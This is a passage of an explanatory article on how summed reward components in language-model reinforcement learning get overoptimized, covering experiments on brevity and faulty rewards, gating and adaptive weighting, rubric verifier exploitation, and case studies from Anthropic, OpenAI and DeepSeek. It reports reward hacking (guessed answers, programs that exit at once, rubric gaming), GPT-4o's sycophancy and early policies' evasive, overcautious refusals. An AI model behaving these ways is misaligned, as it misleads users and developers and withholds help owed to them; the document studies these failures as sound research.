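Li and colleagues tested the prediction by training two open Alibaba models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The correctness component gave a reward of 1 for a final answer that matched the reference, and the brevity component gave 1 for a reply of fewer than 200 tokens. In separate runs, they replaced brevity with a deliberately faulty component that gave 1 for any negative final answer, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems.

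The table shows pass@4, the share of the 1,498 held-out problems for which at least one of four sampled replies was correct. The researchers estimate the noise at about 0.02.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 4B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
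| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Separately standardized components | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Smaller of the two scores | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Auxiliary reward only if correct | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

When trained on the equal sum, both models ended up writing nine-token replies with an answer template and a guess. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the smaller model trained on the sum answered 1, whereas the same model trained on correctness alone wrote 205 tokens of working and reached the right answer, 4. A 199-token reply would have earned the same brevity reward and left room for some working, but aiming for that length would have made the model more likely to exceed the limit.

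Correct answers were unusually hard to produce in this set-up. Li and colleagues cut replies off at 512 tokens, and the untrained 4B model's replies averaged 497, so most of them probably never reached an answer. Only 5% of its individual replies were correct. This is why the guessing policy still scores higher (0.220) than the untrained model (0.076), though it does worse than the model trained on correctness alone.

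The effect was milder on Qwen3-30B-A3B with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Training on an equal sum of correctness and brevity (now for replies under 512 tokens) ended with 57.9% of individual replies correct, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone. The policy fell into the short template early, recovered and then oscillated. With the negative-answer component, the same model matched the correctness-only run for most of training and then collapsed to 4.4%, so a developer who stopped somewhat earlier would have missed the problem.

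Programming gave similar results. Li and colleagues rewarded programs for passing all their tests and for running in under 60 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B scored 0.459 before training, 0.593 after training on correctness alone, and 0.350 after training on the equal sum of the two rewards, so the summed reward made it worse at programming. Its programs were fast, averaging 63 milliseconds instead of 486, but many were wrong. When the speed component rewarded only programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did, the score fell to 0.108 and many of the programs exited at once.

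The results were worse when Li and colleagues added components and trained on the sum of correctness, brevity and negative answers. A short reply with a wrong, negative answer receives a reward of 2, while a long reply with a correct, positive answer receives 1. Both Qwen models learned to write short replies first and then to give negative answers, until every reply was short with a negative answer and fewer than 2% were correct.

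### Why smaller weights don't solve it

Developers can give correctness a larger weight, but Liu and colleagues observed that when one objective is much easier than the others, the policy often maximizes it regardless of the weights. In Li and colleagues' runs, a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the auxiliary component prevented the collapse only for the larger model with the negative-answer component. They also tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 with that component on the smaller model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but in every run almost all answers were eventually negative, and only 2% to 3% were correct.

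This happens partly because of how GRPO standardizes rewards. Suppose a group of eight replies to a hard problem contains four brief replies and no correct ones. With a weight of 1 on brevity, the brief replies get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. With a weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1 and 0. In both cases, after GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the brief replies get an advantage of about +1 and the others about −1. The weight on brevity has no effect unless the group contains a correct reply. Before training, Qwen3-4B produced no correct reply in four attempts on 92% of the held-out problems.

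A variant called Dr.GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation. In the two-action calculation, this restores the effect of the weights, and the primary-favouring action wins whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. Ordinary GRPO doesn't guarantee this when the components are incompatible, and at ρ = 0.2 or below, the auxiliary-favouring action won at every weight ratio the researchers tried, down to 1 to 1,000. But in the language-model experiments, they tested Dr.GRPO only with equal weights, and it collapsed. Nobody has shown whether a small brevity weight would have worked there.

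Another option is to use the smaller of the two scores as the reward. With pass-or-fail components, a reply is then rewarded only if it is both correct and brief, so guessing has no obvious advantage. This minimum rule still failed with the brevity component. Long correct solutions get no reward, so the policy has no incentive to learn to solve problems before it learns to shorten the solutions. But a guess is occasionally both short and right. The rule also failed for the larger model in the negative-answer runs. Only the 5% of problems with a negative solution could produce a reward, so the policy lost nothing by giving negative answers to all the others.

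Li and colleagues also tried the KL penalty. A weak penalty did not prevent the collapse, and a penalty 100 times stronger left the models about as inaccurate as before training. A simplified version of the constrained training method from Moskovitz and colleagues also collapsed.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, Trust-Anchored Gating, makes one component the anchor and pays for the others only when a reply passes it:

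reward = R_anchor × (1 + Σₖ gₖRₖ) / (1 + Σₖ gₖ)

The sums run over the auxiliary components, and the weights gₖ set how much each one matters. If correctness is the anchor and brevity has weight g = 1, a wrong reply earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct reply earns 0.5, and a short correct reply earns 1. In the example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the primary-favouring action now earns 0.505 on average and the auxiliary-favouring action 0.10. Under the same simplifications as before, Li and colleagues prove that training ends at the primary-favouring action for any positive g, provided that attempts at the main task sometimes succeed.

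Liu and colleagues describe earlier systems that made an easy reward conditional on a harder one passing a threshold, and they found that weights came closer to having their intended effect under this rule. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, compares a plain sum, fixed weights, separate standardization and full gating, and reports that only gating worked. It warns against separate standardization in particular, because this gives correctness no more weight than a minor stylistic property.

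The new part of Li and colleagues' method is a way to choose the anchor when a developer does not want to name it in advance. They train a separate copy of the starting model on each component alone for 300 steps and measure its KL divergence per token from the original. The component with the smallest divergence becomes the anchor. They reason that exploiting a weak component usually involves replies that the starting model would almost never write, such as a bare guess, and these produce a large divergence. Correctness had the smallest divergence in every setting. For Qwen3-4B, it was 1.01 nats per token, compared with 4.18 for brevity.

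This test measures how unusual the rewarded behaviour is, which is only loosely related to its importance. If 90% of a model's replies were already polite, making all of them polite would require a divergence of only about 0.1 nats per reply. The test would probably then select politeness over correctness as the anchor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low divergence does not guarantee agreement with the true objective. They also assume that exactly one component deserves priority, which is reasonable for mathematics but less so for an assistant that must be both helpful and safe. The test is unnecessary when the developer already knows that correctness comes first.

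With brevity as the auxiliary component, gating gave a pass@4 of 0.581 on Qwen3-4B and cut the average reply from 310 tokens to 175. The loss in accuracy looks larger when the model has only one attempt, with 43.8% of replies correct compared with 50.3% for training on correctness alone. In programming, gating preserved pass@4 and made the programs somewhat faster. In the three-component test, 45.2% of the 4B model's replies were correct with gating.

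The gate doesn't discourage short wrong answers, because a long wrong answer gets no reward either. On Qwen3-1.7B, 55% of replies were short after gated training, and about 70% of those were wrong. The advantage of gating was much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where the untrained model already got 55% of its replies right. Gated training with a brevity component ended at 62.7% correct. Most alternatives collapsed, but the equal sum and the minimum rule reached between 55% and 62%, as the policy learned to fit its reasoning into the 128-token limit. Training on correctness alone reached 76.6%.

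Gating also does not limit the auxiliary component once the answers are right. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. They standardized each component separately, gated a length reward on each task's main score, and added a second gated reward for writing. Removing the gated rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3.

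The loss in mathematics fits a weakness they describe in groups where every reply is correct. Length alone ranks those replies, and standardization magnifies even tiny differences. If seven of eight correct replies have the same length score and the eighth is lower by 0.01, the eighth gets a combined score of −2.47. A wrong answer in a group where half the replies are correct gets −1.87. The policy is therefore pushed harder to avoid slight extra length on an easy problem than to avoid a mistake on a harder one.

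### A collapse within five steps

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded this trade-off during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on an equally weighted sum of accuracy, format and length scores. The format score required the reasoning and answer to be inside two pairs of tags. The length score was full up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000.

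Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rest of the total, which came from format and length, rose from 1.187 to 1.883. Because the components had equal weights, this gain of 0.696 outweighed the loss of 0.168 on accuracy. Replies also became much shorter. The length score did not reward this, since it was the same for 50 tokens as for 2,000. But a short reply, unlike a long derivation, was almost certain to close its tags before the limit.

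Once most replies are short, well formatted and wrong, a group seldom contains a correct reply for GRPO to reinforce, so recovery becomes difficult. Yuan and colleagues call this shortcut lock-in. Correctness caught up in the idealized example with independent components, but it did not here because the policy could not learn from long solutions it had stopped writing.

Their remedy changes the weights during training. For each component i, it keeps a running average μᵢ, a running standard deviation σᵢ and the latest change in the average, Δᵢ. From these it calculates three factors:

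Sᵢ = softplus(a(μ̄ − μᵢ))

Vᵢ = 1 + bσᵢ/μᵢ

Pᵢ = softplus(−cΔᵢ)

Here μ̄ is the mean of the components' averages, a, b and c are settings, and softplus(x) = log(1 + exp(x)) is smooth and always positive. The original adds a tiny constant to μᵢ in the second factor to avoid division by zero. S is large for a component that lags behind the others, V for one that varies a lot relative to its average, and P for one that is getting worse. The new weight is proportional to SᵢVᵢPᵢ, scaled so that the weights average 1.

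Suppose that accuracy averages 0.20, format and length both average 0.95, and none of these averages is changing. With the settings used for mathematics, a = 5 and b = 1, and all three scores treated as pass-or-fail, the weights are about 2.78 for accuracy and 0.11 each for format and length. A correct reply that fails on both format and length gets a reward of 2.78, while a wrong reply that passes on both gets 0.22. Under equal weights, the correct reply would get 1 and the wrong reply 2.

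The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct as percentages averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with equal weights made the model 18 points less accurate than it was before training. Adaptive weights produced a model that was 23 points more accurate than the equal-weights model, but scored about 24 points lower on format and 25 lower on length. The adaptive-weights model is worse when measured by the equally weighted sum, but anyone who wants right answers would still choose it, unless another program has to read the replies and rejects those with missing tags.

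The size of the gain is uncertain. The main results come from single runs, and one of the three benchmarks, AIME, has only 30 distinct problems. The default settings also gave the highest accuracy of any tested, and the others ranged from 54.5 to 59.1. Even the lowest of these is far above 37.5, so some improvement seems real. The gain also depends considerably on the algorithm. With PPO, equal weights reached 54.3 and adaptive weights 57.8. On another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, equal weights caused no collapse. Accuracy rose from 8.5 to 15.9 while format and length both reached 98, and adaptive weights added 2.7 points.

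In Yuan and colleagues' other tasks, the effect of the equal sum depended on the covariance between components. When they trained models to answer questions with citations, the equal sum raised citation scores but lowered correctness for both models tested on ELI5, one of the two datasets. One reply cited the document that contained the answer, "Rob Davies", but described a government department and never named him. For open-ended chat, the same reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which were highly correlated. The equal sum raised all three, and adaptive weights added less than a point to the average.

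Adaptive weighting has a weakness when components have proxy points, because it raises the weight of whichever component lags, on the assumption that every component should be high. In the mathematics task, the lagging component was also the important one. But if a developer wanted brevity to settle at 0.3, the same rule would raise brevity's weight and push the score above that level.

### Valid scores and bad trades

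The brevity score in Li and colleagues' experiments was accurate throughout. A nine-token reply is brief, and a user may well prefer the shorter of two equally correct replies. Yuan and colleagues likewise stress that the collapse can occur even when every reward is valid. The harm arises because the sum lets the policy trade a correct answer for a property that the developer values much less.

A component that has stopped measuring quality is a different problem. The readability metric that gave 0.99 to an English "translation" was wrong about that reply, and the negative-answer component was wrong about most problems from the start. In such cases, a higher score is worthless or harmful even if every other component stays the same, so the developer needs to repair or replace the score. By contrast, a more precise brevity score would not have helped the Qwen models, but changing when the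 sum rewarded brevity did.

A plot of quality against one component does not distinguish these cases. In the two-action example, true quality is 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times brevity, so brevity always helps when correctness stays fixed. But as the policy moves from the primary-favouring action to the auxiliary-favouring one, average brevity rises from 0.10 to 1 and quality falls from 0.83 to 0.19. The plot slopes downwards by 0.71 per unit of brevity, and a developer could conclude that brevity had passed its proxy point. If attempts at the main task succeeded only 10% of the time outside the joint successes, the same plot would slope slightly upwards, even though the brevity score and its value to the developer would be unchanged.

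A developer can tell the cases apart by comparing replies that are equally correct but differ in length. If people still prefer the shorter ones, the brevity score is sound but has too much weight in the sum. If they prefer the longer ones, brevity has passed the point where it helps, and protecting correctness alone will not be enough.

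## Components pushed too far in larger training runs

Developers of larger models rarely publish comparisons like that. Some have measured quality falling while a component's score rose, which is the strongest evidence available. More often, a developer notices odd behaviour in a trained model and blames one component, usually after changing several other things too. Sometimes a developer limits a component in advance because it expects trouble, which doesn't show that the trouble would have occurred.

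### Longer and shorter answers

In an early study, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when only one component's weight changes. They trained T5-large, a Google model with under a billion parameters, to answer questions from supplied passages, using three reward models. One flagged irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases, another flagged sentences with factual errors, and the third scored the completeness of the whole answer.

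They kept the weights at 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, and tried three weights for relevance. In the table, relevance is the share of phrases that its reward model passed, and factuality is the share of sentences that its reward model passed. ROUGE is again word overlap with a reference answer.

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
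|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 48.99 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 48.72 | 110 |

ROUGE was 48.96 before reinforcement learning. The middle setting raised it by about one point, and the other two left it almost unchanged. Wu and colleagues present the three settings as a way to suit different users, and someone who wants short answers might well choose the first setting.

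Removing the relevance reward had a much larger effect. On a separate set of questions, the completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74 and the average answer length grew from 102 to 179, while the share of relevant phrases fell from 52% to 25%. ROUGE dropped from 44.3 to 38.5, below the model's score of 43.1 before reinforcement learning. The increase in length may explain part of this drop, since the reference answers average only about 65 words.

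### Instructions followed to the letter

Users often add requirements that a short program can check, such as a word limit or a keyword that must appear three times. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models on such requirements using GRPO, with a reward that summed one score per requirement. Their main starting model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI.

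Training on these checks alone made the model much better at following requirements but much worse at general chat. The researchers then added a preference score from a reward model, which recovered most of the lost chat performance.

| Benchmark | Before training | Requirements only | With preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (requirements of kinds used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
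| IFBench (new kinds of requirement) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The damage was mostly confined to chat. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 84.3 to 83.2. In one badly degraded chat sample, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and also required several keywords, at least 972 words and some highlighted text. The model repeated the keywords in bold and did not address the problem.

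Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge how well replies answered the prompt with its requirement removed, and it gave the original model higher scores. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a summary whose words must run through the alphabet in order will be poor. But AlpacaEval prompts contain no such requirements, so nothing in them forced the model to write worse replies.

The combined reward works as follows, where V is the total for the requirements and S is the preference score:

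reward = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7

reward = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

reward = V, if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. With a single requirement worth 1 point, a good reply that meets it earns 2, a poor reply that meets it earns 0.5, and a good reply that misses it earns 0. So the requirement still takes priority over answering well. Raising the preference score further above 7 adds no reward, which limits how much training optimizes that component.

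Pyatkin and colleagues describe the combined model as slightly worse at following instructions, but the drop looks larger in their figures. The model kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. It is also unclear how much of the recovery in chat came from the preference score. The researchers evaluated the combined run after 1,100 steps, whereas they describe their other runs as taking about a day for 2,000, so the combined model may have trained less on the requirements.

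### Rubrics that reward mentioning things

Developers increasingly use rubrics to score answers to open-ended questions. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A language model, called the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. Each criterion is therefore a small component of the reward, and a rubric may contain many.

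In the Scale AI study *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and others the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. To check the results, the researchers gave the same rubrics and replies to three stronger models from different companies.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward kept climbing while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share, by weight, of the verifier's newly credited criteria all three judges rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the reply covered only one part.

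The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with its own questions. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving at the end of training. The GPT-4o-mini policy's curve is one of the clearest published for a rubric reward. It rises and falls like the GPT-2 curves, but it was measured on a benchmark independent of the training set-up.

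The stronger verifier solved only part of the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. The verifier's findings that replies met the criteria were mostly correct, but the criteria left out too much of what makes a reply good.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that completeness rose by 1.07 points in this case, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Criteria that could be met by stating something carried 90.2% of the rubric weight. For example, if a rubric had nine such criteria and one for avoiding false claims, all weighted equally, a reply that made three of the nine points without error would score 0.4. A longer reply that made five of them and added a false claim would score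 0.5. A stock line about consulting a doctor could also satisfy some safety criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence on this mechanism correlational. They did not test it directly by training on a rubric that gave more weight to accuracy and concision. All the judges were language models, which usually favour long replies. That bias would have helped the trained policy, so it probably does not explain why the judges preferred the original.

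The researchers also looked for a way to decide when to stop training without using the three judges. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled replies, and measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those replies without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it had been given the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the judges' scores peaked. A developer can use the gap to decide when to end a run, but not which criteria to change.

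Other researchers change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports another case in which quality rises and then falls while the rubric score keeps improving. To counter this, it leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that a fixed template is less likely to score well. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric during training in response to the policy's replies, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training.

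### Harmlessness and evasion

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. These policies would recommend therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness and underoptimized helpfulness.

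A single preference model learned from both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so the two components were not separate scores in a weighted sum. The balance between them depended on the mix of data and prompts. The two kinds of comparison conflicted so sharply that a model trained on only one kind did worse than chance on the other. Larger preference models handled the conflict better. Raising the weight on harmlessness in training from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

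They supported the diagnosis by comparing the policy's scores with those of the replies in the human comparison data. On prompts designed to provoke harm, the policy scored near the top of that range or above most of it, while on helpfulness prompts it scored well within the range. The researchers attribute this to refusals being much easier to learn than useful answers, since the policy only has to recognize a harmful request. Similarly, the nine-token replies in the Qwen3 experiments earned the brevity reward without doing any mathematics.

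But the labelling method could also explain the behaviour. In the conversations about harm, workers chose the more harmful of two replies, so the model could learn from the data what to avoid, but very little about how to handle a difficult request well. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have workers choose the best reply in future. They did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the labels from those of overoptimization.

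*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a second Anthropic paper, reports a decline measured by human ratings, which is unusual. The researchers asked workers to compare replies from successive stages of training and converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. For the model trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harmlessness, the harmlessness rating fell in the later stages.

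The researchers suspect that the model was becoming more evasive. After collecting the training data, they had changed the instructions to ask workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The reward still reflected the older instructions, under which workers probably favoured evasion. On another measure, a language model's prediction of how harmful a worker would find the conversation, the same policy improved throughout training. The decline therefore depends on counting evasion as a fault, and a developer who didn't count it as one would have seen no reason to stop training.

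The paper mainly proposed replacing the human harmlessness labels with a language model's judgements based on written principles. The resulting models were almost never evasive, but with too much training, some replies to harmful prompts became harsh and many included boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote principles that encouraged overreaction and used 16 principles instead of one. Where the judging model reasoned before choosing, they also limited its stated confidence to between 40% and 60%. They attribute the boilerplate to overtraining, but describe the improvements from these changes only qualitatively and give no curve measuring the effect.

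### Flattery in GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

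Adding a component can have this effect even if the old weight stays the same. Suppose a policy trains with GRPO on one reward, and the developer adds a second, uncorrelated reward with the same standard deviation. The first reward's correlation with the advantage falls from 1 to 0.71, or to 0.45 if the second reward has twice the standard deviation. OpenAI has not said which algorithm or weights it used, so this example only illustrates how dilution could occur.

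The update also changed how the model used memory and introduced fresher data, among other things. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not publish a comparison that removed only the user-feedback reward, which would be needed to tell how much that reward contributed. In its first public statement, reproduced in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI gave the simpler explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

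OpenAI's pre-release tests did not detect the problem. The offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to a trial in which users seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in them.

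OpenAI first adjusted the model's system prompt and then restored the previous version of the model. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results look good. These release changes make the company more likely to catch an overoptimized component before launch, but they don't limit how far training optimizes that component.

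A 2026 case has better evidence for its cause. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and its models began to mention goblins and gremlins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI audited the personality's reward and found that in 76.2% of datasets, the reward scored replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than replies to the same problem without those words.

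OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was active, but the habit spread to other replies. According to *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. The audit closely ties the reward to the words, but nobody measured a loss of quality beyond the words themselves. It does show that restricting a component to certain prompts may not restrict its effects to those prompts.

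### A time limit on the preference score

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much larger model, with about 660 billion parameters, for which the company deliberately limited one component. The final stage of reinforcement learning combined rule-based scores for reasoning problems, reward models for general requests, and a score for keeping the model's reasoning in one language. The formula adds these together, but reasoning prompts received the rule-based scores and general prompts received the reward models' scores, so a pleasanter tone could not make up for an incorrect program. Any conflict had to come from both kinds of prompt updating the same network.

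DeepSeek-AI tested the language score on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, which increasingly mixed languages without it. Adding the score kept the language consistent and left mathematics results about the same, but programming results fell slightly. The company kept the score because people find the output easier to read. Because it chose to accept the drop in programming results, that drop should not be counted as overoptimization.

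The helpfulness reward model caused more concern because, in a run that used it, its score rose while the trained model's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, declined. DeepSeek-AI attributes this kind of decline to systematic biases in the reward model. The reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of replies to questions that did not require reasoning, and it scored only the final summary the user sees, so its score gave little indication of whether the reasoning was sound. The decline was measured, but its cause is uncertain. The trained model may have exploited a flaw in the reward model, or it may have lost some programming skill simply from training on other kinds of request.

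DeepSeek-AI responded by using general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking. This limits how long training can raise the component, regardless of the value it has reached. With a higher learning rate or a different starting model, 400 steps could push the component well past its proxy point or leave it far short. The company published no comparison of different lengths, so the 400-step limit remains a precaution.

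## Constrained RLHF: holding each component at its threshold

Constrained reinforcement learning limits how far a component's score can rise, whereas DeepSeek-AI limited how long its preference score could rise. The developer sets a threshold for each component, ideally at its proxy point, and the training algorithm keeps adjusting the component's weight according to how far its average score is from that threshold.

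### The problem and its multipliers

Reinforcement learning usually treats its task as a Markov decision process. At each step the policy sees a state, picks an action and receives a reward, and its value is the total reward it collects on average. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one reply. A constrained Markov decision process adds further reward functions, each with a threshold. In the form that Moskovitz and colleagues use, the task is to

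maximize v₀ subject to vᵢ ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, N

Here v₀ is the value of the main objective, vᵢ is the average score on component i, and θᵢ is its threshold. A developer can reverse the inequality to set an upper limit or replace it with an equals sign. The constraints apply only to averages, so an intent threshold of 0.48 doesn't specify which replies must match.

The standard way to train under constraints, Lagrangian relaxation, turns each one into an extra term with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier μᵢ:

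L = v₀ + Σᵢ μᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ), with every μᵢ ≥ 0

Updates to the policy raise L, and updates to the multipliers lower it. When a component is below its threshold, the bracket is negative, so lowering L means raising the multiplier. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives the update in its plainest form:

μᵢ ← max{0, μᵢ + η(θᵢ − vᵢ)}

With a step size η of 0.5, a threshold of 0.48 and an average of 0.40, the multiplier rises by 0.04 at each update, which gives the component more weight in the next round of training. When the average is above the threshold, the multiplier falls, but never below zero.

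The multiplier settles only if the component is exactly at its threshold, or if the component is above it and the multiplier is zero. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) derives the same result for agents that may exceed their budget only at a set rate. If the multiplier for a budget settles at a positive value and hasn't hit a cap, the agent exceeds the budget at exactly the permitted rate. When *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a model on preference pairs, the multiplier on a harmfulness cost rose while the cost exceeded its limit and fell once the cost dropped below it.

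Ordinary RLHF often contains one such multiplier already. The adaptive KL penalty that Moskovitz and colleagues used in their standard PPO runs follows the rule

λ ← λ × (1 + η × e), where e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

The penalty strength λ started at 0.2, and the target KL divergence was 0.5. At a KL divergence of 0.55, the relative error e is 0.1, so λ increases. Constrained RLHF gives every reward component an adjustable weight of this kind.

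### One round of training

A run in the GPT-2 experiment had 100 rounds of 1,280 training steps. At the start of each round, the policy generated replies to a random batch of conversation snippets. Each reply received an intent score, a METEOR score and a KL reward, which is the usual penalty for departing from the original GPT-2.

Standard PPO would add these up and train one value model to predict the total. Here each of the three rewards has its own value function and its own advantage. For a given reward, the algorithm first computes the value function's prediction error at each token:

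δₜ = rₜ + γv(sₜ₊₁) − v(sₜ)

A token's advantage is its own δ plus the δ of each later token in the reply, with each δ weighted about 6% less than the one before. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

The algorithm then mixes the advantages into one:

A = (N − Σᵢ wᵢ) A₀ + Σᵢ wᵢAᵢ

A₀ is the advantage for the main objective, which is the KL reward in two of the methods below. Each wᵢ is the multiplier μᵢ passed through a sigmoid, σ(μᵢ) = 1/(1 + exp(−μᵢ)), which keeps it between 0 and 1. With two components and weights of 0.9 for intent and 0.2 for METEOR, the KL reward gets a weight of 2 − 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.9.

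Suppose that a token has advantages of −0.1 for KL, 0.3 for intent and −0.2 for METEOR. Its mixed advantage is −0.09 + 0.27 − 0.04 = 0.14, so training makes the token more likely. If intent later passes its threshold and its weight falls to 0.1, the weight on KL rises to 1.7. The same token now has a mixed advantage of −0.17 + 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.18, and training makes it less likely. (Moskovitz and colleagues call the mixture a convex combination, but the weights add up to N instead of 1. This changes only the size of the update.)

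PPO goes through the collected replies five times in small batches. After each batch it makes a clipped update to the policy, improves the value functions' predictions and adjusts the multipliers. Each multiplier moves so as to reduce

(vᵢ − θᵢ) σ(μᵢ)

which again means up when the component is short of its threshold and down when it is over.

### Four objectives

This setup does not specify what the main objective should be or whether a threshold is a maximum, a minimum or an exact target. Moskovitz and colleagues compared three constrained versions with PPO-SAT, a simpler method without multipliers.

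| Method | Objective | Thresholds | When a component passes its threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-PPO | Maximize the weighted sum of scores | Each score at most θᵢ | Its multiplier rises and pushes the score down |
| μ-PPO | Minimize KL divergence | Each score at least θᵢ | Its weight falls towards zero, leaving only the pull towards the starting model |
| ξ-PPO | Minimize KL divergence | Each score exactly θᵢ | Its weight falls and can turn negative, which pushes the score down |
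| PPO-SAT | Minimize the weighted squared distance from the targets | None | A penalty with a fixed weight grows with the distance |

Only All-PPO literally caps the components. It keeps the ordinary sum as its objective but forbids each score from exceeding its threshold. In μ-PPO the thresholds are floors. This can still prevent overoptimization because the objective is to stay close to the original GPT-2, which would itself be the best policy if there were no floors. Moskovitz and colleagues follow Gao and colleagues in likening KL divergence to a resource that the policy uses up. Once every score has reached its floor, moving further from the original model would use more of that resource for no benefit.

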